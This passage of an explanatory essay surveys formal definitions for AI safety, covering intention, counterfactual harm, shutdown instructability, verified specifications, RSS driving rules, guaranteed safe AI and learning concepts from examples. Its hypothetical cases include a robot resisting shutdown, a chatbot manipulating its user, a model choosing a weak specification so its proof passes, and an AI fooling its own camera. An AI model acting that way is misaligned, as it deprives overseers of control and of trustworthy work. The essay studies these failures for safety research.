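For example, Bob burns down his garage for the insurance money, and the fire destroys Alice's car. He wouldn't light the fire if he were going to get the money anyway, so he intends to get the money. He would still light it if the car were going to be destroyed anyway, so destroying the car is a side effect.

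When several outcomes only jointly justify an action, the full definition uses the smallest sufficient set, as Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner do. It also limits the guarantee to the circumstances in which the action matters. Suppose a spy signals to submarines to lure them into a minefield, but the signal gets lost and they pick that direction at random. The spy doesn't intentionally cause their arrival in that case.

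The definition covers means as well as ends. If a coffee-fetching robot resists attempts to switch it off, it intends to stay on, because it would not resist if it were guaranteed to stay on. Ward and colleagues prove that an agent can intend an outcome only if the causal graph has a path from its decision to the outcome and another from the outcome to its utility. They also give a behavioural version, in which an experimenter makes an outcome certain and observes whether the system changes what it does, and they apply it to reinforcement learning agents and language models. The behavioural version matches the belief-based one only if the system adapts optimally to every such intervention, and a language model could easily fail to adapt for unrelated reasons.

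Suppose Ann's system throws out her tax records with everything else in the storeroom. It intends the room to be empty, since it would have done nothing if the room were going to be empty anyway. But it doesn't intend to destroy the records, even if it knows it will. A rule against intentional harm would therefore not protect them. Lawyers also have a broader notion, indirect intent, which includes almost certain side effects, but Ward and colleagues define only the narrower one.

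### Harm and the two treatments

Richens, Beard and Thompson (2022), in *Counterfactual harm*, start from the most widely accepted account in philosophy, on which an action harms someone if they would have been better off without it. They compare the action a with a default action chosen by the modeller. If a led to outcome y, the harm it caused is

h = Σ P(y* | a, y) × max(0, U(y*) − U(y)), summed over all outcomes y*.

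Here P(y* | a, y) is the probability that the default action would have led to y*, given what actually happened, and U is the affected person's utility. The maximum prevents the chance that the person would have done worse under the default from cancelling out the chance that they would have done better. Swapping the two utilities gives the benefit.

Their main example is a disease that kills half of all untreated patients. Treatment 1 cures 60% of patients and has no effect on the other 40%, so 0.6 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 80% recover. Treatment 2 cures 80% and kills the other 20% through an allergic reaction. If the allergy is unrelated to whether a patient would have recovered untreated, 100 patients divide up as follows:

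| | Treatment 1 | Treatment 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Recover, and would have recovered untreated | 50 | 40 |
| Recover only because of the treatment | 30 | 40 |
| Die, and would have died untreated | 20 | 10 |
| Die, but would have recovered untreated | 0 | 10 |

Richens and colleagues calculate an expected harm of 0 for treatment 1 and 0.1 for treatment 2, with recovery worth 1, death worth 0 and no treatment as the default. The expected benefits are 0.3 and 0.4. Benefit minus harm is therefore 0.3 for both, which is also how much each treatment raises the recovery rate. They prove that the gain in expected utility over the default always equals the expected benefit minus the expected harm. A system that only maximises expected utility is therefore indifferent between the two treatments.

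A system can avoid harm by maximising U − λh, where λ sets how strongly it does so. When λ is 1, treatment 1 scores 0.8 and treatment 2 scores 0.7. A similar penalty would help with the enchanted broom, whose score counted every death, whatever the cause. If the default is that the broom does nothing, a fatal accident that would have happened anyway would not count as harm.

Penalising harm also differs from penalising risk. In another of their examples, an AI manages an investment and can add a guaranteed $10 to the return. An AI that penalises variation in the return never adds the $10, however the penalty is set. It either changes the size of the investment or cancels it, because it doesn't distinguish losses that it causes from losses that the market would have caused anyway. Richens and colleagues prove more generally that, under mild assumptions, for any objective that depends only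 on circumstances, actions and outcomes, some change in the environment would make a needlessly harmful action optimal, even if the system retrained afterwards. They also applied their method to data on the drug aripiprazole. A dose somewhat lower than the most effective one reduced expected harm by 90% and the drug's effect by only 2%.

The 0.1 figure for treatment 2 depends on the assumption about the allergy. If everybody with the allergy would have died untreated, the harm is 0, and if they would all have recovered, it is 0.2. A trial would show the same recovery rates in each case, 50% without treatment and 80% with it. The formula therefore gives only a range for the harm unless we know how the treatment works.

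*Counterfactual Harm* (2025) makes a related objection with an example about antibiotics. They have some probability of harming a patient in this sense, but no doctor can know before prescribing them whether a particular patient will be harmed. Doctors act on unknown individual risks all the time, though, and the difficulty of estimating the overall rate of harm seems more serious.

### Harm as falling below a default

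Beckers, Chockler and Halpern (2022), in *A Causal Analysis of Harm*, use a default level of utility, d, instead of a default action. An action a that leads to outcome o harms a person if

1. U(o) < d, and
2. for some alternative a′ and better outcome o′, doing a rather than a′ caused o rather than o′.

"Caused" has a technical meaning here, which Halpern and Kleiman-Weiner illustrate with a bottle. Suzy throws a rock and shatters it. If she hadn't, Billy would have thrown his and the bottle would still have shattered. The definition therefore allows some variables to be held at their actual values when testing for a cause. Billy didn't actually throw, and if we hold that fixed and remove Suzy's throw, the bottle survives, so her throw is a cause.

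The same authors put a number on harm in *Quantifying Harm* (Beckers, Chockler and Halpern, 2022). For each alternative that meets the second condition, the harm is

max(0, min(d, U(o′)) − U(o)),

and the largest of these values counts. For the two treatments, they take recovery as the default and find that treatment 1 harms 16% of patients and treatment 2 harms 20%. Every death under treatment 2 counts, because the drug killed the patient before the disease could. Under treatment 1, 20% of patients die, and treatment 2 would have saved 80% of those, which makes 16%.

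Richens and colleagues reply that this compares each patient's treatment with the best one available for that patient, whereas medicine normally compares a drug with a placebo. Their objection is convincing for drug trials. If treatment 2 didn't exist, treatment 1 would harm nobody on either definition, so comparing with the best available treatment implies that inventing treatment 2 makes treatment 1 harmful.

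Beckers and colleagues answer that if no treatment is the default, a hospital that treats nobody harms nobody, and leaving patients untreated would be preferable to treatment 2. That follows if the only aim is to minimise harm. But under the rule Richens and colleagues propose, no treatment scores 0.5 and treatment 2 scores 0.8 − 0.1λ, so treatment 2 is better when λ is below 3.

The dispute has spread to precision medicine, as Beckers and colleagues describe in a 2026 revision of their paper. Philip Dawid and Stephen Senn defend the standard practice of treating whenever treatment raises the average recovery rate. Scott Mueller and Judea Pearl want doctors to also consider the separate probabilities of benefit and harm. Beckers and colleagues regard Mueller and Pearl's position as a simpler version of the one in *Counterfactual harm*, with the same weaknesses.

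### Hard cases for the definitions of harm

The two definitions often agree, but for different reasons:

| Case | Richens and colleagues | Beckers and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Alice robs Bob just before Eve would have | Harm, if the modeller excludes Alice's effect on Eve | Harm |
| Two poisoners each give a fatal dose at the same moment | Harm by the pair, but not by either alone | Harm by the pair, but not by either alone |
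| Alice doesn't give Bob her golf clubs | No harm, if keeping them is the default action | No harm, if having no clubs is the default |
| The same, but a club would have deterred a robber | No harm | Harm |
| A car hits a fence to avoid a worse crash | No harm overall | Harm, but not "strict harm" |

In the first case, Bob loses his money whatever Alice does, so a simple comparison shows no harm. Richens and colleagues solve this with a version of their formula that includes only chosen causal paths. If the modeller leaves out the path by which Alice's theft prevents Eve's, the formula counts Alice as harming Bob. Beckers and colleagues get the same answer by holding fixed the fact that Eve didn't rob him. They object that choosing paths gives the modeller too much freedom to get a desired result.

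The case of the two poisoners is harder because neither dose prevents the other from working. The victim would have died even if one poisoner had stayed at home, and excluding a path or holding a fact fixed would not change this. Both definitions have to treat the two doses as one joint action. A rule that forbids each AI system from causing harm by itself would therefore miss cases where two systems each do enough to cause the harm alone.

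Whether an omission counts as harm can depend on the choice of default. Beckers and colleagues compare the golf clubs example with a customer who doesn't tip a waiter. The causal structure is the same, but an American waiter can expect a tip and a European one often can't, so Beckers and colleagues set the default utility higher in America. Richens and colleagues handle such cases by changing the default action instead. If Bob had already paid a shop for the clubs, the default action would be for the clerk to hand them over.

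The robber in the fourth case is a problem for a default utility. For the robber to have harmed Bob, the default utility must be higher than Bob's utility after the robbery. But Alice could have prevented that outcome by giving Bob a club, so she counts as harming him too. A default action avoids this because the modeller can choose keeping the clubs as Alice's default.

Choosing the default action against which harm is measured can be difficult. Suppose a doctor follows the guidelines and the patient has a rare, severe reaction to the drug. Beckers and colleagues argue that following the guidelines is the obvious default here, and an action can't be harmful compared with itself. Richens and colleagues reply that a default is only a baseline, not a judgement about what the doctor should have done, and that no treatment is the natural baseline for this question. Compared with no treatment,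 the drug did harm the patient, which is the right answer, but someone has to recognise which question is being asked before they can choose that baseline.

In the fifth case, a self-driving car steers into a fence and injures its driver, Bob, when the only alternative was a much worse collision. Beckers and colleagues classify this as harm but not strict harm, which also requires that the alternative would have been no worse. Bob claims that he could have avoided both the fence and the collision if the car had alerted him. If he is right and the model includes alerting him as an option, the injury counts as strict harm.

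The choice of default can also reverse a decision. Beckers and colleagues describe a medicine that keeps a patient stable, with a utility of 0.5, and an operation that restores full health, with a utility of 1, but may kill the patient. Suppose the risk of death is 10%. If the default is full health, the medicine causes a harm of 0.5 and the operation an expected harm of 0.1. If the default is 0.5 because the patient has grown used to the medicine, the medicine causes no harm and the operation an expected harm of 0.05. Minimising harm therefore favours the operation in the first case and the medicine in the second, although the operation has a much higher expected utility in both.

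In the storeroom example, whether the system harms Ann depends on the default action its behaviour is compared with. Suppose it ignores her instruction and she loses a tenant who needed the space. The system has harmed her if the default is doing as she asked, but not if the default is doing nothing.

### Following an instruction to shut down

A system follows an instruction in the causal sense if the instruction makes it act. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, define this for the single instruction to shut down. Let H = 0 mean that the person asks the system to shut down, S = 0 that it does shut down, and U the person's utility, with 0 as a neutral level. A system is *shutdown instructable* if it meets three conditions:

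- Obedience: P(S = 0 | do(H = 0)) = 1. If the person were to request shutdown, for whatever reason, the system would certainly shut down.
- Vigilance: with probability 1, the person requests shutdown whenever E[U | what they know] < E[U if S = 0 | what they know]. The system has to make sure of this, for example by not hiding its plans.
- Caution: E[U if S = 0] ≥ 0. Shutting down never leaves the person worse off than neutral on average, so the system can't make itself indispensable.

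They prove that such a system has an expected utility of at least 0 for the person. If the person's information suggests that letting the system continue would be worse than shutting it down, a vigilant person asks it to stop and an obedient system stops. Otherwise, continuing is at least as good as stopping. The expected utility is therefore at least E[U if S = 0], which is at least 0 because the system is cautious.

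A system is *non-obstructive* if, after a change in a person's values and behaviour, running it is still at least as good for them as shutting it down. Carey and Everitt also prove that a system is obedient and ensures vigilance exactly when it is non-obstructive for every change that leaves the person vigilant. This is what they mean by saying that shutdown instructability preserves human autonomy.

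The theorem distinguishes obeying people from correctly guessing what is good for them. Suppose a chatbot manipulates its user, works out from the user's reaction whether the conversation is good for them, and then does the opposite of what they ask. This chatbot may still shut down exactly when it should. But if the user came to care only about being obeyed, their expected utility in the paper's example would be −1, compared with 0 if the chatbot had shut down.

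The definition still permits some manipulation. A system could cure cancer while manipulating people into giving it more computing power, because a vigilant person has no reason to stop it as long as the overall effect is good. Carey and Everitt also show that none of three earlier methods reliably produces shutdown instructable systems. One of these methods, which Soares considered for the broom, compensates a system for being switched off. A system built this way may create other systems that don't shut down.

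Carey and Everitt's own method maximises any chosen reward subject to the three conditions. It works whenever some policy can meet them, but vigilance and caution both refer to the person's true utility function. They acknowledge that anyone who had that function could build a system to maximise it, and would need instructions much less. They hope existing techniques can approximate vigilance and caution, for example by having AI advisers debate a plan or by favouring actions with small, reversible effects.

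The definition of obedience doesn't refer to utility, but it requires a definition of "shut down". Cutting the power is enough for a simple machine, but it could be dangerous if the system runs an electricity network, and useless if the system has passed its work to other systems. Most of Ann's instructions are also more complicated than a choice between stopping and continuing. An obedience condition for her phone call would need a variable for "the storeroom is clear", a concept her colleagues understood in three different ways.

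### What the variables refer to

These definitions specify how concepts relate to each other, but not what their variables refer to. Carey and Everitt label the variable H as the human's request, but nothing in the mathematics of shutdown instructability requires H to come from a human. A system could meet all three conditions if H were the output of a timer and U the timer's supposed utility. Kosoy tries to fill this gap by identifying the user through a short causal loop with the AI.

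Two situations can also have the same causal model but call for different verdicts about harm. Richens and colleagues describe a thief who steals one dollar from Bob, which happens to prevent another thief from stealing two, and someone who shoots Bob to spare him death by torture. The equations for the two cases differ only in the names of the variables, but most people would say that the thief harmed Bob and many would say that the shooter didn't. Richens and colleagues reach these verdicts by following only the direct path in the first case and all the paths in the second. That choice depends on details of the story that aren't in the equations.

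Disagreements about harm therefore become disagreements about the definitions' inputs: the utility function, the default, the available actions and the variables. Beckers and colleagues consider this an advantage, because people who disagree about whether a doctor harmed a patient can see which input they disagree about. This helps a court or a regulator, and it doesn't conflict with Young's more general doubts about specifying harm completely. But an AI that has to act on the definition by itself still needs somebody to supply the inputs.

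## Formal specifications in systems that are proved correct

Engineers sometimes choose the inputs to a definition themselves and then prove that a system always behaves as the definition requires, which is called formal verification. The definition, called the specification, is written in mathematics. The system, called the implementation, is the code or circuit that has to meet the specification. A proof checker confirms each step of the proof.

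A proof that a program meets its specification can't show that the specification expresses what anyone meant. Suppose a programmer specifies a sorting program by requiring its output to be in increasing order, but forgets to require that the output contain the same items as the input. A program that always returns an empty list meets this specification, and a proof checker will accept a proof that it does.

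### The trusted base

The *trusted base* of a proof is everything in which an error could go unnoticed and invalidate the result. It includes the specification, the proof checker and, if engineers have verified only the software, the hardware. Adam Chlipala, who builds verified systems at MIT, explains in *Simplifying Alignment by Expanding Scope* how engineers can shrink the trusted base by proving more.

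A program depends on a compiler to translate it into machine code and a processor to run it. Suppose the program's proof assumes that reading the 101st item of a 100-item list returns a harmless default value, while the compiler's proof assumes that no program ever tries this. Each proof is correct by itself, but the compiler may do anything with such a program, including deleting its safety checks. If engineers instead prove one theorem about all the layers together, this mismatch will make the proof fail. Once the proof succeeds, they have to trust only the proof checker and the specifications at the top and bottom. The specifications in between may still contain errors, but none that could break the top-level guarantee.

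Chlipala has worked on a verified internet-controlled lightbulb and a garage-door opener with verified software. Only the owner should be able to open the garage door. But cryptography can't identify the owner, so the system relies on a secret key that only the owner is supposed to have. A thief who copies the key can open the door without violating the theorem, just as a thief with Ann's key could sign instructions in her name.

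### Safe following distance

In *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017), Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua of Mobileye, a driving technology company, formalised a concept that depends more on human judgement. Their model, Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), interprets the legal duty of care, which requires people to take "reasonable care" when their actions could harm others.

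One argument for proving that a self-driving car is safe is that testing would take too long. To show that a car causes at most one death per billion hours of driving, testers would have to drive it about 30 billion miles, and they would have to start again whenever the planning software changed.

One of their definitions covers a car that follows another along a single lane. The distance between them is safe if the rear car would avoid a collision even in the worst case, where the front car brakes as hard as anyone could reasonably expect and the rear car speeds up until it responds. The minimum safe distance is

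d = v_r ρ + ½aρ² + (v_r + aρ)² / 2b − v_f² / 2B,

or zero if this is negative. Here v_r and v_f are the speeds of the rear and front cars, ρ is the rear car's response time, a is its greatest acceleration during that time, b is the rate at which it then brakes, and B is the front car's hardest braking.

Hasuo (2022), in *Responsibility-Sensitive Safety*, gives example values of ρ = 0.3 s, a = 2 m/s², b = 4 m/s² and B = 8 m/s². If both cars are travelling at 30 m/s (108 km/h):

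1. The rear car covers 30 × 0.3 + ½ × 2 × 0.3² = 9.09 m before it brakes, and its speed rises to 30.6 m/s.
2. It then needs 30.6² / 8 = 117.05 m to stop.
3. The front car stops in 30² / 16 = 56.25 m.

The safe distance is therefore 9.09 + 117.05 − 56.25 = 69.9 m, which the rear car covers in about 2.3 seconds.

The proof relies on the front car braking harder than the rear one. After their speeds become equal, the front car is slower, so the gap shrinks until both have stopped. The gap is therefore smallest at the start or the end, and the formula keeps it above zero at both times. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) gives a machine-checked proof that cars following the RSS rule for this kind of motion don't collide.

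### Which words became numbers

| Ordinary idea | Replacement in the example |
|---|---|
| Reacting promptly | Braking starts within 0.3 s |
| Braking firmly but comfortably | 4 m/s² |
| The hardest braking to expect from the car ahead | 8 m/s² |
| Staying safe | The cars never touch |

The safe distance depends heavily on these values. With a response time of one second, it rises to 102.8 m. It would be 126.1 m if the rear car had to allow for the front car stopping instantly. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues reject that assumption because treating every car ahead as if it were standing still would prevent traffic from flowing normally. They want regulators to set the values.

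Someone still has to judge what is "reasonable" to choose B. Suppose the rear car keeps a distance of 69.9 m and the front car brakes at 10 m/s² instead of 8. In the worst case, the rear car hits it at about 9.5 m/s (34 km/h). The theorem is still true, because it only covers front cars that brake at 8 m/s² or less.

The formula also leaves out many situations. For example, it assumes that neither car moves backwards, but a car might roll back down a hill into the one behind, and most people would then blame the front car. The full model adds definitions for oncoming cars, lane changes, junctions, pedestrians and places with poor visibility. Hasuo points out that there are a huge number of kinds of situation, and that each needs its own rule and proof. The formula also assumes that the car measures positions and speeds correctly.

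RSS starts from five principles in ordinary language, including "Right of way is given, not taken". Hasuo can prove that a car following the distance rule won't collide, but can argue only informally that it behaves responsibly, because the principles have no formal definition. *Algorithmic Ethics* (2021) adds that RSS separates assertive from aggressive driving, and that this boundary depends on what a particular society accepts. The paper expresses the rules in deontic logic, a logic of obligations and permissions, so that people can work out what they imply.

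Even an incomplete set of rules can protect a car whose main software is too complicated to verify. In a design that Hasuo describes, the main software drives as long as the car keeps a safe distance. When the distance is about to become unsafe, a simple switch transfers control to a braking program. Engineers then only have to prove that the switch and the braking program work. In situations that no rule covers, the main software keeps driving without a guarantee of safety.

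### Guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want similar guarantees for AI systems in general. Their proposal combines a world model, a safety specification and a verifier. In the car example, the world model consists of the equations of motion and the braking limits, and the specification is that the cars never collide.

The guarantee can be a probability. Suppose the verifier proves that the AI has at most a probability ε of violating the specification if the world model is right, and the world model has a probability δ of being wrong in some way that matters. Then

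P(violation) ≤ ε + δ.

If ε is one in a million and δ is one in a hundred, the overall limit is about one in a hundred. Proving a smaller ε would hardly lower it, so most of the effort should go into the world model. The limit also doesn't cover any harm that the specification leaves out.

In *Provably safe systems*, Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) argue that building AI to provably meet human requirements is the only way to guarantee safe, controlled artificial general intelligence. They expected this to become feasible soon, with AI helping to write the proofs and analyse the insides of neural networks.

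Critics have compared the proposal with the physical models that engineers use to design bridges. Such models give useful estimates of forces and tolerances, but a strong proof that an AI won't harm anybody would need a model of how people's bodies, and perhaps their minds, respond to whatever the AI does. Supporters reply that they never claimed they could guarantee every property someone might want, but that if a system does guarantee a property, it is worth writing out the proof where practical. They also point to ordinary software failures, such as the faulty CrowdStrike update of 2024, which did billions of dollars of damage.

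The reply is convincing for software, since engineers can often state exactly what a program should never do. It doesn't answer the criticism for specifications that mention harm to people, and Dalrymple and colleagues would need such a specification for their example of an AI that must not harm humans.

### ARIA's programme in 2026

Safeguarded AI, a £59 million programme at the British research agency ARIA, has moved towards the kind of problem where the reply works best. ARIA had planned to pay a team to develop specialised AI systems that would use the programme's tools, but it cancelled that part in late 2025. Dalrymple, who directed the programme at the time, explains in ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025) that general models were improving faster than expected and would probably acquire most of the necessary abilities anyway. ARIA instead broadened its work on the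 tools themselves, which people and AI systems can use to write world models and specifications and to check proofs.

Dalrymple's leading idea for a demonstration was a formally verified firewall to protect the internet connections of power grids, water systems and air traffic control. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* describes a later decision to focus the programme's applications on cybersecurity. The current aim, according to ARIA's *Funded projects*, is to show that fleets of AI agents can model and verify critical systems. Funding for cybersecurity work is open. Many of the theoretical projects are still active, but others have closed, including Kosoy's project on learning theory.

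A firewall's specification can refer to data packets and secret keys without defining harm or intention, so the new aim is much easier to achieve than a general guarantee against harm. But success would provide little evidence about whether anyone can formalise concepts like "human". The programme still works on how people should write and check specifications. ARIA's *Safeguarded AI programme thesis v2* includes the question of how humans and AI can collaborate effectively on writing and reviewing formal documents.

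### Chlipala's case for leaving people out

In 2026 Chlipala suggested that the top-level specification for an advanced AI might not need to mention humans. He compares people to a complex legacy system, old software that engineers have to work with although nobody designed it to be easy to understand. Evolution likewise never favoured people whose values were easy to express in code.

A complicated specification leads to a complicated implementation and a complicated proof. If a specification has N separate concerns and any two can interact, the proof may need on the order of N² cases. Ten concerns form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950. In Ann's storeroom, for example, moving the tax records into the corridor keeps them safe but blocks the fire exit. Good design can avoid this growth by keeping many concerns separate, but people's concerns often can't be separated.

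Chlipala also worries about goals such as coherent extrapolated volition, which require an AI to work out what people would want. While still learning this, the AI might manipulate people's social media feeds to see how they react, or confine everyone in simulations.

Chlipala's alternative relies on an analogy with memory safety. Roughly, a programming language is memory-safe if one part of a program can't interfere with memory that belongs to another. Programmers agree that Rust has this property and C doesn't, but it is hard to define exactly. Chlipala argues that nobody needs to define it. Memory safety matters because it lets engineers prove things about each part of a program separately. If they can do that, they already have what they wanted from it. In the same way, an AI could build detailed models of people as internal components, and engineers could prove that these models serve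 some simpler top-level goal.

The analogy has an important weakness, because a proof of the whole system catches an internal error only if that error could break the top-level property. A memory bug that lets strangers open the garage would break the opener's theorem, so the proof would fail. But if the top-level goal is an empty storeroom by Friday, the system can achieve it with a model of Ann that omits her tax records. The proof would not catch this error, even though it matters a great deal to Ann. The top-level goal therefore has to depend on people somehow, even if it describes them in other terms.

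### Testing the proposed alternative

*An Anthropic Principle for Formulations of AI Alignment*, one of Chlipala's follow-up articles, gives such a description. The AI should look for units of computation that are above a certain size and whose parts work closely together towards the same goals. If one such unit is inside another, only the largest counts. Chlipala argues that a society able to think about AI alignment will probably consist of individuals with roughly human computing power, so the rule should find the right beneficiaries without mentioning humans. Some of the cases below are his, and the others caused trouble for explicit criteria.

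| Case | Result under the rule |
|---|---|
| A culture of human cells | Excluded, because it computes far too little |
| A fresh corpse | Excluded |
| Identical twins | Two individuals |
| One half of a person's brain | Excluded, because the whole brain is a larger unit |
| A company | Probably excluded, because its staff don't act as one |
| A young child | Possibly excluded |
| A large supercomputer | Probably included |

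The rule does better than the DNA criterion on the first three cases, but Chlipala acknowledges problems with the last two. To include children, he considers counting anything that will predictably develop enough computing power, but this might also include embryos. He estimates that a human brain performs the equivalent of 10^15 operations per second and the Frontier supercomputer 10^18, so any minimum low enough to include Ann also includes Frontier. An AI that had to serve as many individuals as possible could build computers that are very easy to satisfy, much as Hibbard's emotion recogniser would reward tiny smiling dolls.

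A specification that identifies individuals must also define what the AI should do for them. One of Chlipala's suggestions is a rule of noninterference, which would measure how much the AI disturbs the statistical patterns in each individual. Clearing Ann's storeroom and curing her of an illness would both disturb her patterns. The measure would need some way to distinguish help from interference, and that distinction probably depends on what she wants.

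Another of the follow-ups, *Paperclips Can't Fight Back*, argues that the choice of goal may matter less than people think. Even an AI that wanted only paperclips would have to defend them against unexpected threats. Signals can't travel faster than light, so a central mind would often respond too late, and the AI would spread many separate intelligent minds through space, each adapted to local conditions. Several readers worried that these minds might suffer constantly or feel nothing. Chlipala replied that he knew of no rigorous definition of torment that applies beyond human brains, and that the main elements of subjective experience are useful enough to appear in any capable mind.

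This reply is speculative. Even if it is right, it implies only that there will be minds, not that any will be human. Chlipala accepts that the AI would still need some special deference to human-like intelligence, so the specification would again have to include "human" or something close to it.

### From ordinary language to a formal specification

In *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, Chlipala argues that people who want AI to regenerate large programs repeatedly should use unambiguous specification languages instead of ordinary language. Most people can't write in such languages, but a language model can translate for them, a process called automatic formalisation.

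A proof checker can't check whether a specification correctly translates an ordinary sentence, because the sentence has no exact mathematical meaning to compare it with. In 2025 Ye and colleagues tested models on *VERINA*, a set of 189 programming tasks for which people had already written correct specifications. Given one attempt per task, the best model wrote a specification that was neither too loose nor too strict for only about half of them. Models have improved greatly since then, so this figure doesn't show what the best ones can do now. The tasks were also much easier to judge than Ann's request, which has no correct specification to compare a model's answer with.

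Dalrymple expects a proof checker to be much harder for an AI to cheat than a set of tests, because a proof has to cover every case. But this applies only when someone else sets the specification. A model that writes both the specification and the proof can make its work easier by choosing a weak specification, such as one that lets a sorting program return an empty list.

People can catch some of these errors by asking what a specification permits. If the model formalises "clear the storeroom" as "no object is inside the room on Friday", Ann could ask for a few plans that satisfy this specification. She would probably reject it if she saw a plan that burned the contents. But she might not notice that another plan loses her tax records in a crate labelled "old catalogues".

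### What undecidability rules out

Some researchers have argued that proofs about intelligent machines are impossible in principle. In 2021 Manuel Alfonseca and colleagues based such an argument on the halting problem, the task of deciding for every program whether it will eventually stop. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no program can do this.

We can adapt the argument to Ann's office. For any program P, we can build a machine that runs P and then, if P stops, shreds her tax records. A checker that could tell for every possible machine whether it will shred the records could therefore tell whether any program stops. This would solve the halting problem, so no such checker can exist.

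By Rice's theorem, a more general result, no algorithm can decide for every program whether the input–output function it computes has a given property, unless all such functions have that property or none does. Fox (2024), in *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines*, shows that the theorem can't in general be used to settle whether a machine has a given trait, such as being intelligent, contained or moral. For example, running a program for a thousand and one steps is enough to find out whether it takes more than a thousand steps on a given input. Rice's theorem doesn't apply to this property because it depends on how the program works, not only on what it computes. Fox concludes that deciding whether an arbitrary machine is contained or moral is not necessarily impossible.

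Engineers may be able to prove a property of a particular machine even when that property is undecidable for arbitrary machines. For example, a short proof can show that a program stops after counting down from ten. Engineers can design a machine and its proof together, and refuse to run anything without a proof. The verified garage-door opener works this way, and so could a system that can only move Ann's boxes to places she has approved.

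A checker of this kind will reject some safe machines, because some may have no proof in the formal system the checker uses and others may have proofs that nobody has found. A rule that accepts only proved plans could therefore leave Ann's storeroom full on Friday, even if her system had produced a plan that would have worked.

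## Defining a concept by examples and questions

When nobody can write a good specification of a concept, programmers can show a machine labelled examples of it. They collect cases x₁, x₂, ..., xₙ, attach a label yᵢ to each, and have a program search for a rule f such that f(xᵢ) = yᵢ for as many cases as possible. The labellers only need to recognise the concept.

Labeled examples alone don't determine the answer for any unlabeled case. Suppose ten yes-or-no features describe every possible case, which makes 2^10 = 1,024 cases, and somebody labels 100 of them. A rule can give either answer in each of the other 924 cases, so 2^924 rules fit all the labels. Which one the machine learns depends on its design, for example a prior that favors simple rules.

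A learning program's design often leads it to the intended concept, which is why cat recognisers work on new photographs. But learning can go badly wrong when two features always occur together in the examples. Soares retells an old parable about a program that learned to detect tanks hidden in woods. It did very well on photographs held back from training but poorly on new ones. The photographs with tanks came from a cloudy day and those without from a sunny day, so the program had learned to recognise brightness.

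### Strawberries, plastic strawberries and pictures of strawberries

In Arbital's *Identifying causal goal concepts from sensory data*, a teacher holds objects up to a webcam and tells an AI which are strawberries. The teacher means that the thing causing these pixels is a strawberry, but the AI receives only the pixels. At least three rules fit if the teacher shows only real strawberries and things that look nothing like them:

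| Case | "Strawberry" | "Strawberry, real or plastic" | "Strawberry image on this camera" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real strawberry held up to the camera (in training) | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Lemon held up to the camera (in training) | No | No | No |
| Plastic strawberry held up to the camera | No | Yes | Yes |
| Photograph of a strawberry held up to the camera | No | No | Yes |
| Real strawberry in a closed fridge | Yes | Yes | No |

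An AI with the last rule could achieve its goal by putting a picture in front of its webcam.

More examples help up to a point. A plastic strawberry labelled "no" rules out the second rule. A photograph labelled "no" rules out the third, but the AI could replace it with a stricter rule about the exact pixels that real strawberries produce. To exclude every rule about single images, the teacher would need a fake that looks identical to a real strawberry on camera but is labelled "no". The AI would then have to use other evidence, such as having seen the teacher take the fake out of a toy box. Even then, it might learn a rule about longer stretches of video.

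Arbital therefore describes a test that is still difficult, in which the AI has a causal model of its surroundings, can learn concepts at any level of that model, and can fool its own senses. It passes if it pursues the real object anyway. The concept itself is clear enough here, since *identify goal concept* says people have a good enough idea of what they mean by "strawberry", at least while nobody is deliberately trying to fool them.

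Ann's past instructions, like training data, can fit more than one rule. Suppose her system learns from 500 earlier requests, and her words matched what she wanted in all of them. "Do what Ann said" and "do what Ann meant" both fit all 500, but they differ when she asks for a clear storeroom and has forgotten that her tax records are in it.

### Working out values that nobody has demonstrated

People never get the chance to demonstrate most of what they care about. *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) gives the example of not wanting a scorpion in the bedroom. De Font-Reaulx is confident that Emmanuel Macron's cousin, whom he has never met, shares this wish, because a scorpion threatens other things that nearly everybody values, such as health.

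He proposes that an AI should infer values from other values as well as from behaviour. In his formula, the value of an outcome o is

V(o) = r(o) + Σ [expected value of x if o happens − expected value of x if it doesn't], summed over the outcomes x that o affects,

where r(o) is the value that o has for its own sake. Suppose Ann doesn't care about her tax records for their own sake, but losing them would raise her risk of a £10,000 fine from 1% to 40%. The value of losing them is then −£4,000 + £100 = −£3,900. The system can work this out even if Ann has never lost a document.

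This fills many gaps in the examples, but the AI still needs a source for the basic values. The formula also uses the person's own beliefs, which may be wrong. De Font-Reaulx leaves open what an AI should do for somebody who smokes only because he thinks it is harmless.

### Letting persons recognise other persons

Linda Linsefors, an AI safety researcher, suggested a way to define "person" with a supply of examples that never ends. In *Extensive and Reflexive Personhood Definition*, the AI starts with two built-in assumptions: that it can model any person as having beliefs and preferences, and that persons are better than chance at recognising other persons. It also has a rough detector to begin with, such as a program that recognises faces, or one particular person it can question. It then

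1. asks everyone it already counts as a person who else is one;
2. counts someone as a person if most of them agree;
3. repeats this with the new group.

The AI's goal is to satisfy the combined preferences of all persons, which gives it a reason to find out who counts as a person. This definition of "person" doesn't depend on a particular ontology, and it can expand to include aliens or animals without anyone having to decide about them in advance.

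The result can depend on the starting group. Linsefors worries about a small cult whose members believe that only they are real people. Suppose a town of 1,000 has ten such cultists and 990 ordinary residents who recognise everybody, and the AI reconsiders the whole list in each round. If it starts with six ordinary residents and four cultists, each ordinary resident gets six votes out of ten, and the whole town soon counts. If it starts with four ordinary residents and six cultists, each ordinary resident gets only four votes, and the list shrinks to the ten cultists. Both results are stable, and the residents' beliefs are the same in both cases.

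Whether errors spread depends on whether people share them. If 101 persons each judge a case correctly 60% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is right about 98% of the time. But if 60 of them have the same prejudice, the majority will be wrong in every round, so being better than chance is not enough. Linsefors acknowledges that humans have been "embarrassingly slow" to accept that all humans are persons, though she thinks they usually do eventually.

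An attacker could also create many simple programs that all vote for each other. If the first detector accepts faces on a screen, 1,001 generated faces would outvote the town. Linsefors concludes that the simple version isn't safe. A reply to her post adds that the AI might change what people want so that their preferences are easier to satisfy.

### Model splintering and concept extrapolation

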